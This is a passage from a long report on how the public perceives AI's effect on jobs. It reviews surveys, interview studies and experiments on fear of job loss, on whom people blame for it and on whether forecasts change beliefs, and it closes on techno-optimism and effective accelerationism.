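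The low ranking limits what the large percentages can predict. A respondent who picks "fewer jobs" from a list has spent a few seconds on the subject and given up nothing, so the answer doesn't show whether they would change their vote, retrain or join a union because of AI. People who strongly fear losing their own jobs are more likely to do these things than people who only expect the total number of jobs in the country to fall.

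## What people fear losing, and whom they blame

Workers who fear losing their jobs may be worried about more than the wage. Denise's 24-year-old son answers customers' messages for an insurance company. The job gives him an income and some status, since he can tell his relatives that he works in insurance. It also gives him colleagues to eat with on the late shift and, on good days, a sense of purpose, as when he helps a family claim for a flooded kitchen. If AI took over his job, the government could replace the income with a monthly payment, but it would find it much harder to provide status, purpose and a place among other people.

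### Why people value their work

In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, about 2,000 each in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He works at Oxford and at the AI company Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. The polling organisation More in Common filled quotas for age, gender, education and region. Quotas make a sample resemble the country in those respects, but not necessarily in others, such as willingness to answer surveys. The online sample in India is clearly unrepresentative, since 77% have degrees and 84% have white-collar jobs.

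Workers rated the importance of nine features of work on a four-point scale. Jacobs grouped eight of them under four headings, leaving out "having time and space to be myself", averaged each worker's ratings, and assigned the worker to the heading with the highest average:

| Profile | What matters most | All | Britain | US | Denmark | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 34% | 34% | 30% | 35% |
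| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 32% | 38% | 19% | 15% |
| Community | Belonging and socialising | 23% | 24% | 18% | 28% | 22% |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 10% | 11% | 22% | 27% |

Low-income workers are almost as likely as high-income workers to prioritise purpose, with 32% and 34% respectively having the intrinsic profile. But the table understates the importance of pay. About a third of these workers gave their top rating to two or three headings, and Jacobs broke each tie in favour of the heading that fewer workers rate so highly, so someone who gave the maximum rating to both pay and purpose counts as intrinsic. If every tie involved pay, as many as 58% of workers would have rated it at least as highly as anything else.

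Jacobs also tried to measure how much the other benefits are worth to people. The smallest guaranteed income for which someone would quit is, in his model,

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is current pay, N_W is what the person gets from the job apart from pay, N_NW is what they would get from life without it, and α converts these benefits into money. Suppose two people each earn $40,000. One would miss the job's purpose and company as much as $8,000 a year, and would quit only for $48,000, or 120% of current pay. The other would enjoy the free time so much that $28,000, or 70%, would be enough.

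In the survey, workers considered offers to quit that rose from 60% to 120% of their pay. A slight majority would quit for 80%, and about three quarters for 100%. According to the model, this means most workers value life outside their job more than the job's non-financial benefits. But one in five refused even 120%, with refusal rates of 23% among intrinsic workers and 14% among transactional ones. The question was hypothetical, and quitting differs from being replaced because someone who leaves by choice still knows that the employer wanted their work.

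Status-driven workers would quit for the least. Half of them would quit for 70% of their pay, compared with 80% for transactional and community workers and 90% for intrinsic ones. But when Jacobs asked what they would do with a basic income if they lost their job, 55% said they would look for other paid work or start a business. They seem to think they can get recognition elsewhere, and they were the most confident of finding an equally good job.

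### Who feels threatened

In the same survey, 37% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years. White-collar workers were more likely to think so (40%) than manual and service workers (29%), as ratings of exposure to AI would predict. Other polls found more worry among people on lower incomes, but Jacobs asked workers how likely they thought job loss was rather than how much it worried them.

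Jacobs measured perceived personal threat by combining this answer with three others about the worker's own job and industry, and measured perceived threat to society with five questions about the country. Transactional workers were the most pessimistic about society and had the highest threat score overall. Community and status-driven workers were more concerned about their own jobs, and the status-driven group had relatively little concern about society.

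This last contrast is partly a difference between countries. Danes and Indians make up 69% of the status-driven workers but 33% of the transactional ones, and in both countries workers thought AI would be better for society than for themselves. British and American workers thought the opposite. But when Jacobs held country constant, along with income, age and education, status-driven workers were still the least negative about AI's effect on national politics, one of the five questions about society.

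People who expect AI to replace their jobs don't always fear it. Among workers who expected this, 54% of the status-driven thought AI would have a positive effect on the amount of work in their industry, compared with 23% of the transactional. A status-driven programmer may expect to lose the current job but find a better one, while a transactional colleague expects only to lose a salary. Jacobs stresses that these differences don't show that values cause attitudes, because people in dull or insecure jobs may come to care mainly about the pay.

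### What people say in their own words

To hear concerns that a fixed list of survey answers might leave out, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview during one week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude asked what they wanted from AI, then whether its development could conflict with that hope or with anything they valued. Claude also sorted the answers by concern, and one person could have several.

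Jobs and the economy came up in 22.3% of the interviews, second only to AI's unreliability at 26.7%. This category covers unemployment, wages and inequality, so it corresponds roughly to income. Another 11.7% of interviews touched on meaning and creativity, which includes the fear that AI will take away people's purpose. Status and the company of colleagues have no separate categories, so we can't tell how often people mentioned them. Status does appear in individual answers, such as that of a Colombian who recalled being known as an excellent writer and wondered why anyone would still take the trouble.

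Anthropic had heard similar complaints in an earlier test of the interviewing tool on 1,250 professionals, including 125 in creative work. Most said that AI made them more productive, but the creative workers in particular described social stigma and existential concerns, The Decoder reported. Higher productivity doesn't remove these worries about status and purpose.

The large study probably understates fear about jobs. The participants were volunteers who had found Claude useful enough to open an account, they were talking to an AI company's product, and they described their hopes first. People who had lost work to AI and wanted nothing more to do with it were unlikely to take part.

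Anthropic (2026) also commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans from its online panel in November and December 2025, using a list of 20 possible harms. Of these respondents, 64% were worried about job loss, whereas only 24.6% of the North Americans in the interviews had raised jobs or the economy. Part of the difference is that all the interviewees used AI. In the YouGov survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use it. But 54% is still more than double 24.6%, so much of the gap is probably because the list reminded people of worries they would not have brought up themselves.

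In the interviews, general worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across types of job. But Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that people in the most exposed quarter of jobs were three times as likely as those in the least exposed quarter to say that AI was already replacing their own role or soon would. People early in their careers also said this much more often than senior workers. Anthropic measured exposure by the tasks for which people actually use Claude, which is narrower than counting every task AI could do. Claude inferred occupation and career stage from passing remarks, so some classifications will be wrong.

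The more AI had sped up people's work, the more they feared for their own role. Those it had slowed down were also more fearful, including some artists and writers who found it too rigid to help them but could still lose commissions to it.

### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They used a language model to convert the 11,790 usable metaphors into numbers, so that an algorithm could group those with similar meanings. They then merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors.

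The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant and a robot at 8% each. Fifty-seven people, or 0.5%, described AI as a thief, and some of them were thinking of stolen writing and art rather than jobs. "Thief" was the only one of the 20 metaphors that the researchers' method rated as cold on average, and people who used it trusted AI less. Over the whole period, metaphors became warmer and more human-like.

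This suggests that job loss was not part of most people's basic idea of what AI is. It doesn't mean that only one American in 200 feared for their job, because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and someone who compares it to a calculator may still expect it to replace accountants. The sample matched the population in age, gender, education and ethnicity, but people who take paid surveys online are probably more at ease with software than most. The study also ended before public opinion of AI soured in 2025 and 2026.

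People who think of AI as a tool rather than a thief might be quicker to blame whoever uses it when a job disappears, because a tool does not act on its own. Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

### Machines, foreigners and employers

People can fear a loss without blaming anyone for it, and they may not blame whatever they think caused it. Denise's son could believe that a chatbot caused his dismissal and still blame the managers who bought it, the company that built it, the government that allowed it, or nobody.

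Most research on this subject predates ChatGPT and concerns factory work. In *Misattributed blame?* (2021), Nicole Wu argued that American workers blamed foreigners for the effects of automation. She used a 2016 national survey in which people described their work, and matched about 2,650 of them to occupations. She then gave each occupation Frey and Osborne's probability of automation. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after Wu accounted for education, income, party and nationalism. Their risk was not clearly linked to their views on offshoring (moving work abroad), perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

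People in automatable jobs may also face foreign competition, which would make their hostility to trade reasonable. Wu therefore repeated the analysis with only workers who face little foreign competition, such as teachers and restaurant servers, and found the same pattern. This makes misplaced blame more plausible but doesn't prove it, because Wu never asked these workers whom they blamed, and something else about people in high-risk occupations could explain their views on trade.

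Wu suggests several reasons why people did not blame machines. Politicians can point to foreigners as rivals and propose a tariff or a wall, but they have no equally simple remedy for automation. People also like technology. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing it would be bad. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue, based on a formal model and a survey experiment in the United States, that populist politicians also have a strategic reason to talk about offshoring. Nationalist voters agree on limiting imports but are divided over limiting automation, which would also hurt American companies that sell technology.

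News outlets can give readers different culprits for the same layoffs. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) describe how newspapers covered General Motors factory closures during Donald Trump's first presidency. Local papers gave more space to workers and their unions. The financial press focused on the company's savings and government policy, while more political outlets recalled Trump's promises to save American jobs.

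Whom or what people blame for job loss matters even when they are wrong. Diana Mutz found in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021) that even a single job loss can seem like a threat to the nation when people blame it on trade, and can strengthen white Americans' sense of national superiority. Correcting people's explanation for job loss may not change their politics. In three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, telling people about automation did not change their views on trade or immigration, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

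There is much less evidence on whom people blame when the machine is AI. In the YouGov survey, 47% of Americans chose making AI companies legally liable for harm as one of the three best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, more than chose any other measure. This suggests that many people hold the developers responsible, but the question covered every kind of harm, not just job loss. Some interviewees who described losing work spoke of their employer. An American technical support specialist told Anthropic that "my company wanted to replace me with an AI system". A few published quotations can't show how common this is, especially since Anthropic chose them.

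Some people may blame the political system. In Jacobs' British sample, workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to agree that the system is rigged in favour of the rich and powerful. Yet across all four countries, workers who thought AI likely to replace their own job were not clearly more likely to favour right-wing or populist parties. Wu's finding about automation may therefore not apply to AI, though Jacobs measured party choice rather than views on trade and immigration.

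### Young Americans who say AI took a job

The polling company Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 between July 29 and August 4, 2026, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Axios' *Youth poll* reports that 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. However, Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* cites research that AI causes far fewer job losses than people think.

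Since many people can know the same person who lost a job, losses of about 0.3% of workers could produce the poll's 27%. But Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI is only about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs. At that rate, a person who would hear if any of 100 randomly chosen workers lost their job has a 12% chance of knowing someone affected. To reach 27%, they would need to know about 240 workers that well. Few people do, and layoffs tend to cluster in the same companies and circles of friends, which lowers the chance further. The poll result therefore looks too high, but not absurdly so, and Goldman's count is itself uncertain.

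People can sincerely give pollsters wrong answers. Suppose the insurance company dismisses Denise's son three months after putting a chatbot on its website. He has watched the chatbot answer customers and heard his manager praise it, so he tells the pollster that AI took his job. Five friends who heard the story from him say the same. All six are wrong, because the chatbot mainly resets passwords. He doesn't know that the company has stopped selling home insurance in two states, which halved the number of messages, or that a contractor in Manila now answers most of the rest.

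The mistake is hard to avoid. Saying that he lost his job because of AI means that he would still have it if the company had never bought the software, and he can't observe what would have happened then. He knows what he saw and what his employer told him, and some employers have their own reasons for blaming AI. Even Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had payroll records for millions of people, do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap they found.

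Young people are also looking for an explanation for the weak job market. In the Generation Lab poll, 35% said it would be very difficult to find a job if they were looking, and 43% said somewhat difficult. Hiring slowed while AI was spreading, so it is natural to connect the two. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, said "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". Hostility to AI probably doesn't fully explain why young people blame it, since 71% of respondents were at least as comfortable with it as they had been a year earlier.

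People can also miss AI's effect on hiring. A graduate who gets no interview because a bank uses AI for its junior analysts' work has not lost a job, and will probably never learn why the bank didn't call. The poll question doesn't count these people, although the payroll research suggests that reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap among young workers. Young Americans may therefore overestimate how many people AI has put out of work and underestimate how many it has kept from being hired.

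If many of the 27% are mistaken, they are blaming a machine for losses that had other causes, which is the reverse of the error Wu described. The conditions that Wu thought protected machines from blame have weakened. AI now has well-known companies and executives behind it, some of whom have publicly predicted mass job losses, and Americans have become less fond of it. Wu warned that workers who misidentify the cause of their troubles may demand policies that don't help them. Workers who wrongly blame AI could do the same, for example by demanding a ban on chatbots, which would not bring back the work that the insurance company sent to Manila.

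## Whether forecasts of automation change people's minds

Researchers have used survey experiments to measure whether forecasts of automation change people's beliefs about job loss, their worry about it, and their support for policies to address it. They often find that one changes while the others don't. Suppose Denise, the dental hygienist from Ohio, reads that experts expect AI to replace office clerks by 2030. She may now expect her son's job at the insurance company to last five more years instead of fifteen. But she may not worry more if he is already looking for other work, and she may not come to support a policy such as a tax on firms that automate.

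### One forecast with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people take automation more seriously when it seems closer. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One of these groups read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing their job, and said which policies they supported. This account of the study comes from *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), published by Menon's university, UC Merced.

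Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. If so, job losses two years away should alarm people more than job losses 36 years away. But according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation or public money for retraining. People who read any of the three forecasts were somewhat more worried about technological unemployment than people who read none, but they supported the same policies. Their expected dates for automation changed only slightly.

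The university's account mentions slightly more anxiety among people who read the shorter timelines, which is hard to reconcile with its more detailed finding that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. Ignoring a forecast that seems implausible is not stubborn, although they use that word for Americans' beliefs about automation. US unemployment is 4.0% and 2026 is almost over, so people who did not expect mass job loss by then judged that forecast well.

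The experiment could also have missed modest effects. Effects are often measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. If 100 people are ranked by how worried they are, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations moves the middle person up about four places, and a rise of 0.5 moves that person up about nineteen. With four equal groups of 610, chance alone could make two groups differ by about 0.11 standard deviations (1.96 × √(2/610)). This figure falls to about 0.09 when all 1,830 readers are compared with the 610 non-readers. The lack of a clear rise in worry after the 2026 and 2030 forecasts is therefore evidence against large effects but not small ones.

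### Figures that people can compare with their own guess

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, surveyed 2,399 full-time employees in the United States and 1,726 in Japan in May and June 2024. All worked in fields that are probably highly exposed to AI. The employees estimated what share of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. Some then read that a well-known study put the share at 14%, others that it was 47%, and everyone answered again.

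The 47% figure comes from Frey and Osborne. Aoki and colleagues told respondents that AI could "replace" these jobs because they feared people would find "exposed" ambiguous. Respondents therefore saw the number much as news reports had presented it, without the qualification that it was not a forecast of job losses.

Leaving aside other influences on the second answer, a simple rule describes how people revised their estimates:

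new estimate = old estimate + w × (published figure − old estimate)

Someone who ignores the figure has a w of 0, and someone who adopts it has a w of 1. The average w for the ten-year estimates was 0.11 in Japan and 0.07 in the United States, and for the one-year estimates it was only 0.03 and 0.02. If two Americans both expected AI to replace 30% of jobs within ten years, and one then read the figure 47% while the other read 14%, their new estimates would differ by only about 2.3 percentage points (0.07 × 33).

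This average combines people who changed their estimates a good deal with many who did not change them at all. Some 46% of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese kept the same ten-year estimate. Americans who were unsure of their first estimate had a w of 0.15, while those who were confident had about 0.05. People who weigh new evidence against what they already know should behave this way. The low weights also look reasonable because respondents did not know who had written the "well-known study" or which year its figure referred to.

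People who came to expect more job losses responded differently in Japan and the United States. In Japan, 75% of those who saw the higher figure wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who saw the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups, but people who raised their estimate expected weaker demand for their own occupation in the short term.

For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 employed Germans in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Respondents estimated how many of their occupation's core tasks a computer or computer-controlled machine could do. A random group then saw the estimate from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. On average, respondents had guessed too low, especially in the most automatable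 occupations. Seeing the official estimate raised their concern about their professional future by 0.10 standard deviations and their expectation of change at work by 0.13.

The estimate also affected workers' training plans. Workers in highly automatable occupations who had not seen it put their chance of taking further training at 37.6%. Those who had seen it put their chance 4.6 percentage points higher, almost level with workers in less automatable occupations, whose plans the estimate did not change. But when the researchers offered details of courses and funding, workers who had seen the estimate asked for them no more often than those who had not. Many respondents gave lack of money or employer support as their main reason for not training, and seeing the estimate does not provide either.

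Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, studied political views as well as plans. They surveyed 4,284 American workers and job seekers, who on average put their chance of losing a job to automation, robots or AI within ten years at 35%. Half then read the average answer that people in their occupation had given to the same question in 2020. Golin and Rauh told some of this half that the figure came from people in similar jobs, and others that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford. The second description overstated the economists' role, since they had only analysed the workers' guesses. The figure had a slightly larger effect on support for redistribution when it was credited to other workers.

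People who learned that the figure was higher than they had guessed wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income, and were more inclined to join a union, but they were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. A figure at least 50 percentage points above their guess raised the average income tax rate they preferred by 4 points and roughly doubled the basic income they wanted. Few people can have seen so large a gap, because it requires a figure of at least 50%, and even in the most worried broad occupational groups the average guess was just under half.

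Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) point out in *Rage Against the Machine?* that Zhang had earlier given people both general and job-specific information about automation, and that both changed people's factual beliefs but neither changed the policies they supported. Golin and Rauh's results may therefore owe less to the forecasts being about people's own jobs than to their method, which separated people who received bad news from people who received good news.

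Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about automation and jobs, including the finding that automation had not reduced total employment. Participants became less concerned, but their demand for policies rose or fell depending on what they had believed beforehand. An average effect of zero on policy views, like the one Menon and Zhang found, could therefore hide opposite changes among different people.

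### Seeing AI do the work

A demonstration might persuade people who distrust forecasts. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they did most often. A translator, for example, might watch it translate. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Golin and Rauh's respondents, who had read a probability without seeing a demonstration, did want more redistribution. Perhaps people who watch software do their work think first about restraining it, while people who read that they may lose their job think first about lost income.

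Using AI can reassure people about it. In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age people in Britain three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult document. About half the participants were encouraged to use ChatGPT. This group felt no more at risk of losing their jobs than the rest, and were more likely to think that AI would benefit them and society. They also supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to gain from AI but were thinking of others who would lose. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, which in mid-2023 made them early adopters, so less confident workers might have reacted differently.

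Later surveys suggest the opposite. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, questioned about 25,100 American workers in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Among users, perceived risk was 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of AI use a week, even within the same broad occupation and demographic group.

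The American survey was not an experiment, so the causation could run in the other direction. Frightened workers may practise with AI to protect themselves, and firms that plan to cut jobs may press their staff to use it. But differences in how people used AI could plausibly explain why the two studies disagree. Nearly half of the less fearful users in the American survey used AI for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful ones, who more often used it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. All three of Haslberger's tasks involved reading and writing, and the participants had a 2023 chatbot to help them. People learn much less about AI's ability to replace them when ChatGPT tidies up their email than programmers do when they watch it write a program.

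Experience of AI may also affect people's views of their own jobs differently from their views of the country. Jacobs found this in Denmark and especially in India, where using AI at work was associated with a perceived threat 0.28 standard deviations higher for one's own job but 0.17 lower for society.

### Managers and employers

The largest effects on plans are among managers, who decide what other workers do. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025) and showed each a video of about two minutes. One video summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and a third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

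Managers who saw the displacement video scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than the neutral group on their intention to adopt AI or argue for it. About two in three of them were below the neutral group's average. Their staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations. Both effects were larger among managers who had expected to hire. Merritt and colleagues read these results as a preference for leaving things as they are. The productivity video had no effect on average, though it made managers with little experience of AI more willing to argue for it.

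The managers' prior beliefs probably explain much of this difference. More than half expected AI to help their workers, and only 13% expected it to displace them. Most had already heard about the productivity gains, but the evidence of displacement contradicted what they believed. Like the German workers who had underestimated how automatable their jobs were, they responded most to information they did not expect.

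However, the managers only stated their intentions, minutes after watching the video. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, could check what employers did. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they surveyed German tax advisers and showed some of them the Federal Employment Agency's estimates of the share of core tasks that could be automated in their offices' jobs: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified assistants, 62% for the advisers themselves and 57% for auditors. The advisers had guessed lower, and they raised their estimates after seeing these figures, particularly for the less senior jobs. They then expected higher revenue and profits, with hardly any increase in wages, but they did not change their hiring plans. Brüll and colleagues matched the responses to job advertisements and found no change in vacancies either.

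The tax advisers also became more open to adopting AI, whereas Merritt's managers became less open to it. The advisers had read about what software could do rather than about workers who had lost out. German tax offices have also struggled for years to find clerks, so software that does a clerk's work helps with a shortage. A manager with a full team may see such software mainly as a source of conflict.

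### News about benefits, harms and catastrophe

Most people hear about AI from the news, which covers much more than employment. In May 2024, researchers gave American adults one of two mock news articles of just over 400 words, then asked about AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The article about AI's benefits raised the average answer by 0.4 on a seven-point scale, and a parallel article about its risks lowered it by 0.8. The positive article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, while the negative one reduced it by 0.67. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive one left views on regulation unchanged.

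These effects are sizeable, and much larger than those of an earlier experiment in which one-sentence messages moved support for developing AI by only a few percentage points. But the articles covered five subjects, so nobody can tell how much the passages about jobs contributed. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which excluded nobody from the comparison group because it had no article to read. The remaining readers were probably more attentive than the comparison group, which weakens the advantage of random assignment.

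Some critics fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as job loss. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which was much greater throughout. The experiments do not show whether years of such headlines could crowd job loss out of the news, since that depends on what editors choose to print.

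Messages about job loss can also affect attitudes to things other than AI. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes two further experiments in Britain and the United States, in which people considered futures where AI either replaced human labour or created jobs. The researchers conclude that people who see AI as a replacement for workers become less satisfied with democracy. So a forecast may have political effects even if it doesn't change someone's views on basic income.

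### Why the polls have moved

Pew's figure for what people expect nationally rose seven points in less than two years, and Gallup's figure for workers' worry about their own jobs rose seven points in one year. These increases need explaining if people's beliefs are so hard to change.

Putting the changes on the same scale explains part of the puzzle. If people's expectations follow a bell curve, and everyone beyond a certain point on it answers "fewer jobs", then Pew's rise from 64% to 71% means that the whole curve has moved by about 0.2 standard deviations.

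| Change | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| National expectation, Pew, 2024 to 2026 | 0.19 |
| Worry about one's own job, Gallup, 2025 to 2026 | 0.23 |
| German workers' concern after seeing how automatable their occupation is (Lergetporer and colleagues) | 0.10 |
| Managers' staffing intentions after the displacement video (Merritt and colleagues) | 0.2 (fall) |
| Managers' intention to adopt or promote AI after the same video (Merritt and colleagues) | 0.4–0.5 (fall) |

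Almost two years of news and experience changed national expectations only about twice as much as one official estimate changed German workers' concern, and less than half as much as a short video changed managers' plans. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ. The change in the polls stands out more for its persistence than its size. The experiments mostly recorded answers given within minutes. When Battiston and colleagues followed up with people about two months after showing them politicians' narratives about AI, they found no lasting effect on the policies people supported.

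Repeated exposure could turn short-lived effects into a lasting one. Suppose that each alarming story raises a person's expectation of job loss by 0.1 standard deviations, and that half of the remaining effect wears off every month. Someone who reads one such story a month will eventually be 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2 standard deviations, above where they started, which is about the change Pew recorded. The effect size and the rate of decay are invented, but the example shows that a small effect in an experiment is compatible with a large trend in the polls.

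If this explanation is right, pessimism should stay level while the supply of stories is steady, keep rising only if the stories become more frequent or more convincing, and fall back within months if news coverage shifts to other topics. People who have heard more about AI should be more pessimistic, as Pew found internationally. One more forecast should have little effect on people who have already heard dozens, because an experiment measures only what the extra message adds. Menon and Zhang's respondents had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT.

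A second possibility is that people discount predictions but are persuaded by layoffs. Worry should then rise after announcements that mention AI, and rise most in the industries and social circles where people lose jobs. The timing partly fits, since Pew and Reuters/Ipsos polled people in June 2026, just after the wave of layoffs in May that companies blamed on AI. The explanation could hold even if AI did not cause the layoffs, and Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on layoffs or vacancies in exposed occupations. By October, companies were blaming AI for very few job cuts, so if announcements are the main cause of worry, polls in early 2027 should show less of it than polls in summer 2026.

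Using AI should mainly affect people's fear for their own jobs, mostly among those who use it heavily for their central tasks. This could help explain why personal worry rose proportionally much faster in Gallup's polling than the expectation of national job losses. But the number of users has not grown enough to explain much of the rise. In Hartley's survey, users saw a risk seven points higher than non-users did, so if another tenth of the workforce took up AI and became as fearful as existing users, average perceived risk would rise by only 0.7 points. The share of American workers using AI also levelled off in the second half of 2025. Longer hours of use are not enough either. At 3.2 points for every ten hours, a seven-point rise would take about 22 more hours a week, and the typical user spends five. Use can explain much of the trend only if an hour with AI has become more alarming,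 which is possible because the systems have improved. It is a poor explanation for the rise in expected national losses, because Jacobs found that users in Denmark and India were less worried about society.

The age of the experiments makes their results harder to judge. The German workers saw their estimates in 2022, and the British participants tried ChatGPT in 2023. The surveys by Menon and Zhang and by Aoki and colleagues date from the first half of 2024. If people dismissed the forecasts because AI did not yet seem capable enough, the same texts should have a larger effect now, but if they had simply heard it all before, the effect should be even smaller. The strong reaction of Merritt's managers in late 2025 slightly favours the first explanation, but they were a different audience watching a different message.

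Repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment with later dates would be a direct test, especially if the researchers questioned the same people again after several months. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a newer experiment that ran from June 16 to 27, 2026, and randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions. Its planned outcomes include expectations about the labour market, support for redistribution and for regulating AI, and whether people opt in to upskilling. Opting in is better evidence of a changed mind than a stated intention to train.

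## Techno-optimism and the accelerationist case about jobs

Investors and executives who tell the public not to worry about AI and jobs usually rely on an economic argument much older than AI. Many combine this argument with a broad faith in technology, and some also demand that nobody slow its development. A person can hold any one of these positions without the others.

### What techno-optimists believe

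In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that good outweighs bad in the world, or will come to do so, in large part because of technology. By a stance he means beliefs and attitudes that a person maintains over time. Improvement alone doesn't meet this definition. If life were miserable and everyone got one extra ice cream a week, things would be slightly better, but Danaher doesn't think that would justify optimism. Improvement may still be the more useful test for decisions about AI, since a voter can want to know whether AI will make working life better or worse without having a view on whether the world as a whole is good.

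Techno-optimism varies in strength. The strongest techno-optimists believe that good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. Moderate optimists think that a good outcome is more likely than not and that technology plays an important part in it. Weak optimists think only that good may prevail by a small margin, with technology helping.

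Techno-optimism, whether strong or weak, needs four premises: a claim about what the facts are or will be, a claim about which values matter, a judgment that the facts are good by those values, and a claim that technology is largely responsible. If AI let everyone work twenty hours a week for today's income, people who value free time would call that a good outcome, but people who value recognition or purpose at work, like many of the workers Jacobs surveyed, might not, even if both groups agreed on every forecast. A techno-optimist can also expect most jobs to disappear and welcome it, as Danaher did in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*.

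Technological determinism is the view that at least some technological development is beyond human control. Pessimists can hold it too, because it doesn't imply that the results will be good. Accelerationism concerns the speed of development, and many optimists reject it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, calls himself a techno-optimist but thinks reaching a good future requires working on the risks. The economist Noah Smith, in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, points out that someone could think progress is inevitable but beneficial only under the right policies, or the reverse. Hopefulness differs from all these views because it doesn't require a theory of technology. The students in the King's College study who felt good about their own job prospects while expecting trouble for the country were hopeful without being techno-optimists.

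Danaher concludes that the strong form of techno-optimism is indefensible because nobody can reliably predict distant technologies. He defends a modest version in which a good outcome is possible, depends partly on collective action, and becomes more likely if people believe they can achieve it and if they build the institutions it needs. Under this version, workers have no guarantee about jobs, and governments have a lot of work to do.

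### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter, where a user calling himself Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded an AI hardware company. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a March 2023 discussion transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders of e/acc had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

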